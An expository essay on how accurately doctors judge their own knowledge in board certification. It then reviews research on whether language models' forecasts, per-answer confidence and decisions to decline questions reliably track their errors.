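Specialty boards have quickly adopted frequent questions. The American Board of Medical Specialties made them a standard for all its member boards in 2021. By 2023, 18 of the 24 boards offered them, according to *Best Practices for Longitudinal Assessment in Continuing Certification* (2025), a set of guidelines from the boards' measurement experts. All 24 offered them by June 2026. More than 40,000 anesthesiologists now take part each year, according to the American Board of Anesthesiology's *A decade of minutes that matter* (2026).

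Doctors seem to like the format. On a platform that seven boards share, over 95% of participants called the experience a "helpful learning tool". But a doctor's opinion that she has learned something is another self-assessment, so it cannot replace a test of what she knows.

The best evidence of learning comes from repeated questions. Sun and colleagues found that doctors answered 68.3% of first-time questions correctly and 75.5% of first repeats, typically about ten months later. The first figure is an average across all first-time questions. In June 2026, the American Board of Anesthesiology wrongly presented the result as a rise from 68% to 76% on questions that doctors had first got wrong, where their initial score was zero by definition.

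If the repeats were mostly questions the doctors had missed, the result is better than the board's description suggests, because without any learning, doctors should do worse than average on questions they have already missed. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary practice or from remembering a particular question.

Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) reports stronger evidence from a randomised trial, in which Ting Wang and colleagues studied 16,751 family physicians in the Continuous Knowledge Self-Assessment. Repeating material improved both the physicians' learning and the match between their confidence and their knowledge, with the greatest benefit after two exposures. The analysis focused on questions they had first answered incorrectly, so it supports repetition as a way to correct known gaps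 but does not establish that doctors became better at noticing gaps in material they had never seen.

Family physicians have scored higher on the newer quarterly certification assessment than on the one-day examination, according to Almanac's *Changes in Family Medicine Certification Examination Performance in Longitudinal Assessment* (2025). The increase does not necessarily mean that they know more, because doctors can choose which assessment to take and the two have different conditions.

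Voluntary programmes also tend to miss the doctors who could benefit most. In Wingrove's data, completing all four quarters of the self-assessment was most strongly associated with later scores among doctors who had done worst on their previous examination. But only 21.3% of doctors in the lowest-scoring third on the later assessment had completed at least two quarters, compared with 29.1% in the highest-scoring third.

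The benefit to patients is even less certain. Patients of internists who scored higher on their board's frequent assessment had fewer readmissions and deaths after leaving hospital, according to *Do Recertification Scores Really Matter?*, an article by Rosh Review, a company that sells examination preparation. This suggests that the questions measure something relevant to care, but it does not show that answering them improves care, because doctors who already knew more would have scored higher and perhaps had better results anyway.

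Evidence on the older certification requirements is mixed. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked participation to better outcomes, 14 found no association and three found a negative one. The studies were too weak for firm conclusions, and the count has the same limitations as the one in the 2006 JAMA review. The boards' experts view this research more favourably, but they too call for studies of whether the link with patient care holds under the new format. They also call for further study of how useful confidence ratings are.

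Boards could test the effect on care without withholding the programme from anyone. They could assign some doctors extra questions on blood thinners and others extra questions on antibiotics, then compare how each group prescribes both kinds of drug.

### The case for teaching self-assessment

Medical schools and residencies have introduced portfolios, learning plans and written reflection, but trainees mostly use these to think about work they have finished. In the Canadian residency that Lee and Ross studied, the programme expects supervisors to write about 40 notes a year on each resident and encourages residents to write a similar number about themselves. Residents wrote far fewer notes than their supervisors. They wrote them after seeing the patient, which may help with the next case but does not train them to notice trouble during the current one. Confidence ratings in certification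 are closer to self-monitoring because each rating concerns a single answer.

Lee and Ross still defend teaching self-assessment because residents will soon have to choose their own training without a supervisor, and judging their work now gives them practice while somebody can correct them. Feedback on performance alone may not make residents' self-assessments more accurate, so Lee and Ross suggest giving feedback on the self-assessments as well. If a resident rated her examination as competent but had missed a heart murmur, her supervisor would point out both the missed murmur and the mistaken rating.

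Eva's advice does not rule out such conversations, since they too show people their limits. The disagreement is about whether what people learn from them carries over to other work. If the resident learns only that she misses murmurs, she has learned something useful about one skill. Teaching self-assessment as a general skill would be justified only if she also became better at judging other skills, such as how well she explains a diagnosis.

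*On the challenges of embedding assessments of self-regulated learning into licensure activities* (Neufeld, 2022) discusses whether licensing should assess how students plan, monitor and adjust their own learning. Neufeld argues that measuring this validly remains a major challenge. A student who memorises standard phrases may score 91% on a clinical examination, while one who studies for deeper understanding scores 71%. He leans towards supporting self-regulated learning and measuring how well students use what they know to learn something new.

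Marks might also encourage students to express self-doubt they don't feel. One trainee in Sargeant's focus groups already described reflective learning as "another hoop" to jump through.

### Doubting without asking

A doctor who recognises her limits may still not ask for help, because asking takes time and can lower other people's opinion of her. Fraundorf and colleagues report that asking may be harder for people from socially disadvantaged groups, who can fear that a request will confirm a stereotype of low ability. The evidence on time is less consistent, and one study found that the time needed to request help made no difference.

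Physicians in Sargeant's study described the same pressure. One kept quiet in case a question exposed a lack of medical knowledge. Members of the small learning groups found it easier to admit ignorance because they trusted the others not to judge them. Students needed some confidence before they could ask for feedback at all. When one student phoned a supervisor about a patient, the supervisor said that the decision was right and that calling had been a good idea. A reply like that makes the next call easier and takes the supervisor almost no effort.

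Looking something up can make it harder for a doctor to distinguish what she knows from what she can find. Experiments on internet searches suggested that people may afterwards credit themselves with knowledge that came from the source. This affects how to interpret the boards' data. An anesthesiologist with one minute for a question must rely largely on memory, but a family physician in the Continuous Knowledge Self-Assessment can check a reference first. Her high confidence in that answer may be justified without showing much about what she would know unaided.

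*Leveraging Large Language Models to Advance Certification, Physician Learning, and Diagnostic Excellence* (2025) describes how the American Board of Family Medicine is introducing language models into its self-assessment to improve physicians' learning and diagnostic accuracy. If doctors also use a model to answer the questions, a single confidence rating will combine their trust in themselves with their trust in the model. A board could separate the two by asking for an answer and a confidence rating before the doctor consults anything, and again afterwards.

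## Whether language models show the same split in their self-reports

A family doctor who checks a diagnosis with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, needs to know when to trust the reply. She can ask the model how sure it is. The research on doctors suggests the hypothesis that a model's general claims about its ability should be less reliable than its judgement of a specific answer, and that its behaviour, such as declining to answer, may be more informative than any rating it gives.

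The hypothesis rests on an analogy, which could easily fail. Doctors misjudge their overall ability partly because they forget cases, often never learn how a case turned out, and like to think well of themselves. A model has no past patients to remember and usually starts a conversation without a record of how its earlier answers turned out, so if it shows the same split, the cause is probably different.

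Four kinds of self-report need separate tests:

| Self-report | From a doctor | From a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of overall performance | Saying that she knows hypertension well | Expecting to get 17 of 22 questions right |
| Probability before a given task | Doubting, on reading a referral, that she can manage the patient | Giving itself a 72% chance of fixing a software bug |
| Judgement of a finished answer | Rating her confidence in a diagnosis | Giving a 92% chance that the finished repair works |
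| Behavioural signal | Calling a colleague | Declining a question, or answering differently when asked again |

### Forecasts of a total score

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots and human participants to forecast their total score before answering a set of questions, rate their confidence in each answer, and estimate their total score again afterward. The chatbots were versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The tasks included naming 20 sketches, answering 22 trivia questions, and answering 30 questions about a university whose data were mostly not public.

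The last column gives the AUC for confidence in single answers, where 0.50 is guessing.

| Task | Participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | Humans | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| Trivia (22) | Humans | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
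| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| University (30) | Humans | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

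Gemini's results on the sketches fit the hypothesis. It recognised fewer than one in 20 and afterwards estimated 14 in 20, yet its confidence tended to be higher when it was right. The AUC of 0.74 is uncertain, though, because Gemini gave only about 28 right answers in 600 attempts. Sonnet showed the reverse pattern on the university questions. Its forecasts were off by an average of about one question in 30, but its confidence in single answers was almost useless for finding errors. It resembles Doctor E in the invented example, who predicted her score exactly but could not say which answers were wrong.

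The weak correlations for doctors concern their rank among colleagues. A similar figure for the chatbots is the correlation between their average forecasts and average scores, which is about −0.05 for the trivia and 0.07 for the university questions. Four models are far too few for a stable estimate, but the forecasts would have misled anyone using them to choose a model, since Sonnet had the best trivia score and made the lowest forecast.

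Xu and her colleagues obtained a result that counts against the hypothesis. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed three models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. They compared these forecasts with the confidence that the models stated when answering questions in the usual way. Their measure of calibration groups judgements by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

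calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of judgements in a group and *N* is the total. Each cell below gives two errors in percentage points, first for the confidence stated with an answer and then for the forecast.

| Questions | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert physics | 47.0 / 16.7 | 55.6 / 16.7 | 43.4 / 21.1 |
| Expert chemistry | 50.7 / 22.2 | 51.8 / 21.7 | 48.5 / 16.1 |
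| High school biology | 2.1 / 10.3 | 2.3 / 11.3 | 2.9 / 6.1 |

On the expert questions, the forecasts were much better calibrated than the models' confidence in individual answers. On the easy biology questions they were worse, probably because models tend to state high confidence in every answer, which is appropriate when nearly every answer is right. However, a forecast of four correct answers out of ten does not show which six are wrong. The models had also seen the questions before making their forecasts, so they were not making a general claim about their ability.

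Xu and colleagues also found that models stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. Ehrlinger and Dunning's participants likewise changed their estimates when they heard a different description of the same test. A doctor who tells a model that it is a leading cardiologist may therefore raise its stated confidence without making it more accurate.

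### Before and after a single task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with introducing the "probability that I know" for single questions in 2022 and showing that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly.

More recent work has moved to tasks that take several steps. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task, and separately had it try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Claude models that were more capable overall made this distinction better, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

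If the analogy with doctors holds, a model should judge itself more accurately once it has worked on the problem. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models for their confidence before and after they solved each trivia question, mathematics problem or logic puzzle.

| Model | Task | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
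| | Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| | Logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Five of the six figures rose, but only Claude's improvement in mathematics is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. On logic, Claude's calibration error increased from 0.34 to 0.47 after it attempted the puzzles. Kale suggests that long reasoning can produce false certainty. Alternatively, the limit of 450 tokens per response, a few hundred words, may have cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. The experiment should be repeated with a higher limit.

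Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. When a model had invented a fact, its average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, higher than for other kinds of error. A user who checked only answers given with low confidence would miss many of these invented facts.

There is even less evidence from longer tasks that doing the work improves the judgement. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 software repairs that often required changes to several files. A fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished repair.

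| Model | Actual success | Estimate after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With 100 tasks, none of the three differences in AUC is statistically significant, but all are in the same direction. A plausible repair may make a reviewing model more confident when it would otherwise have taken into account how hard the task was. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. However, GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad repairs, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart.

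The reviewer in this experiment had not done the work, so it was more like a colleague with identical training who reads the chart than a doctor who notices trouble during a case. Barkan and colleagues came closer to testing self-monitoring by asking the working model to estimate its chance of success after each step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as a task progressed. Only four of the ten models tested distinguished success from failure significantly better at the end of a task than after the first step.

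Growing doubt was not necessarily useful either. In Kaddour's study, the average estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's chances of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its work to 17% at three-quarters. It fell slightly more on the tasks where the model eventually succeeded. An engineer who stopped the work whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned successful repairs as well as failed ones.

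### Answers that a model treats as its own

A chatbot receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked six models how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked.

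The label alone caused the increase. The researchers presented all four options of each multiple-choice question, so the model had not necessarily chosen the answer attributed to it. Because three of the four options were wrong, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration, so this design also makes the damage to calibration look large. For the larger Llama model, the increase was only 1.5 to 11 points. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT, which rated its own repairs 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own.

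Reasoning before answering may reduce resolution, the difference in a model's confidence between right and wrong answers. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), which covers 57 subjects, reports that seven models assigned higher probabilities to their answers when they reasoned first, and that the increase was larger for wrong answers. An equal increase for every answer would leave resolution unchanged. If, for example, confidence rose from 90% to 95% on right answers and from 70% to 85% on wrong ones, the difference would fall from 20 points to 10. Right answers had less room to rise, which may explain part of the result, but a user who relies on the difference loses information either way.

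### Asking about effort

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask models about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate seven aspects of each answer from 1 to 10, across 38 tasks in fields such as coding, science and languages. The aspects included confidence, effort, ability, understanding and how pleasant the task was.

Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because it compares the best of seven ratings with one chosen in advance. But effort also gave less optimistic estimates and was most often the best predictor across fields. Confidence and ability predicted errors better on questions that mainly required recalling a fact.

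Internal medicine residents, too, reported more effort on the cases they got wrong. But a model can rate a task as effortful because it has learned that such tasks are hard, even if it detects nothing wrong with its own answer. This is a serious possibility when 38 tasks are pooled. Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer some evidence that it is not the full explanation. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and reported effort still predicted errors after the researchers adjusted for outside ratings of difficulty. They leave open whether the ratings reflect genuine self-monitoring.

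### Medical questions

Stated confidence has been particularly uninformative in medicine, at least with older models. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* describes a test of four systems on 237 questions. Together, the systems gave 224 wrong answers and rated their confidence below 8 out of 10 on only 18 of these (8%). Answers rated below 8 were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 24% for all answers. A low rating was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but checking only those answers would have missed about nine in ten errors. Canadian licensing candidates flagged a similarly small share of their wrong answers.

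The same models may contain better information about their own accuracy than they state. According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 stated confidence above 80% on American medical examination questions whether they were right or wrong. To write an answer, a model also computes a probability for the option it chooses, though ordinary chatbots don't show this number to doctors. That probability was significantly more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right.

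Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, asked 20 models to estimate the chance that their answers to 100 difficult medical questions were wrong. The researchers compared each estimate with an expected error rate. They calculated this from the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*, which they had inferred from the answers of all the models:

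*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

Models of similar ability differed widely in how accurate their self-assessments were. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ability scores reported, but the mismatch between estimated and expected error was 1.06 for GPT-5 and 4.13 for Gemini. Structured reflection on the diagnosis did not reliably reduce the mismatch, which rose to 5.87 for Gemini.

Telling the models how hard each question was reduced Gemini's mismatch to 1.59 and helped most of the others. The hint was the average expected error rate across models, calculated from the same formula as the standard used to score them, so a model could improve by copying the hint. The improvement therefore does not show that the models became better at noticing their own errors. The method is a form of informed self-assessment and could be useful to a hospital that has such error-rate data.

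### Declining to answer

If models' behaviour reflects their ability more accurately than their stated confidence does, they should decline the questions they would get wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this on difficult tasks. They first made each model answer every question, then let it decline, sometimes after it had reflected on its confidence or expected effort.

Their published figures allow a rough reconstruction of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results, assuming its answers would have been equally accurate in every condition. Out of 100 questions, it would get 72 wrong. With permission to decline but no instruction to reflect, it would decline about 14 of those 72 and about 1 of the 28 it would get right. If told to reflect on its confidence, it would decline about 24 of the 72, and if told to reflect on effort, about 31, along with about 2 it would get right. As in the experiments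 with students, the model shows more doubt when told to consider it.

Gemini 3 Flash declined very few questions overall and, by the same calculation, only about 2% of those it would have got wrong. Yet its ratings before the tasks helped predict which ones it would fail. It resembled a doctor who knows she is unsure but does not call for help. In this case the stated ratings were more informative than the behaviour, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

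Barkan and colleagues added a price for failure. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each worth $1 for success and −$1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If *h* is the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and *f* the share of unsolvable ones, then:

expected profit per contract = (*h* − *f*) / 2

The difference *h* − *f* is the same measure as *D* in the worked example with four doctors, except that declined contracts replace flagged cases. A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, however good its probabilities are.

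The models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon became more cautious, accepting only about half, and its profits rose, but its stated probabilities distinguished solvable tasks from unsolvable ones no better than before. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were broadly consistent with the probabilities they stated, so they did not reveal a hidden, more accurate self-assessment. The decisions were poor mainly because the stated probabilities were too high.

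### Repeating the question

Disagreement between repeated answers is another possible warning sign, as when a doctor asks a model the same question five times and gets three different diagnoses. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model that has learned something false can repeat it every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that the stated confidence of two models helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while agreement was a poor substitute.

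Disagreement between a model's answers can also be harmless. If someone repeatedly asks for a drug that treats high blood pressure, the model may name a different one each time and always be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that as questions had more correct answers, accuracy rose but confidence fell under most methods, including one based on consistency. Repeating a question is therefore a better check on a drug dose with one correct value than on a list of possible diagnoses.

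### What training changes

Developers first train a model on text and then usually train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after this further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error rose by 13.1.

Training can change the confidence a model reports without changing how well it detects its own errors. Suppose a model has an internal signal that is weaker when its answer is wrong. If trainers reward replies that sound certain, the model may learn to report 95% confidence in every answer even though the signal remains. Different training could teach it to report confidence that matches the signal, and users might then mistake better reporting for better error detection.

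*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own* (2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after researchers trained models to predict their own success. Before training, the researchers used the confidence that the models stated in words. Afterwards they used a probe, a simple formula applied to the models' internal activity. The training may have helped a great deal, but the two figures do not show how much of the gain came from the change in measurement.

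### A test on a common scale

Cash and colleagues obtained global and item-level judgements from the same models on the same questions. But they scored global estimates by how many questions they were off and item-level confidence by AUC, so the scores can't show which judgement was more accurate. Xu's study used calibration for both, which doesn't measure whether the models could identify their errors.

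A better test would use at least 30 different models and several hundred new questions on, say, ten medical topics. Running one chatbot 100 times cannot replace testing different models, because its forecasts vary little. ChatGPT-4o's trivia forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.9 questions, compared with 3.8 for the human participants.

Each model would first forecast its overall score and its score on each topic, without seeing the questions. It would then estimate its chance of answering each question correctly, answer it, and rate the finished answer. These steps would take place in separate conversations because an earlier rating could influence a later one. In a final round, the model could decline a question or pay a small fee to consult a stronger model.

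Researchers could score every self-report with the bet used earlier for doctors and students. They would pick two models for the overall forecasts and two answers from one model for the item-level ratings. They should also compare different models' confidence on the same question, as in the study proposed for physicians.

The stricter test proposed for students would also show whether a model's confidence reflected its own ability or just the difficulty of the question. On the sketches, ChatGPT's average confidence in each word correlated 0.88 with that of the human participants, so both sets of ratings may largely reflect how recognisable the drawings were. If one model's confidence predicted another model's errors as well as its own, its ratings would still be useful for finding hard questions, but a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer would learn as much by asking a different model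 how hard the question was.
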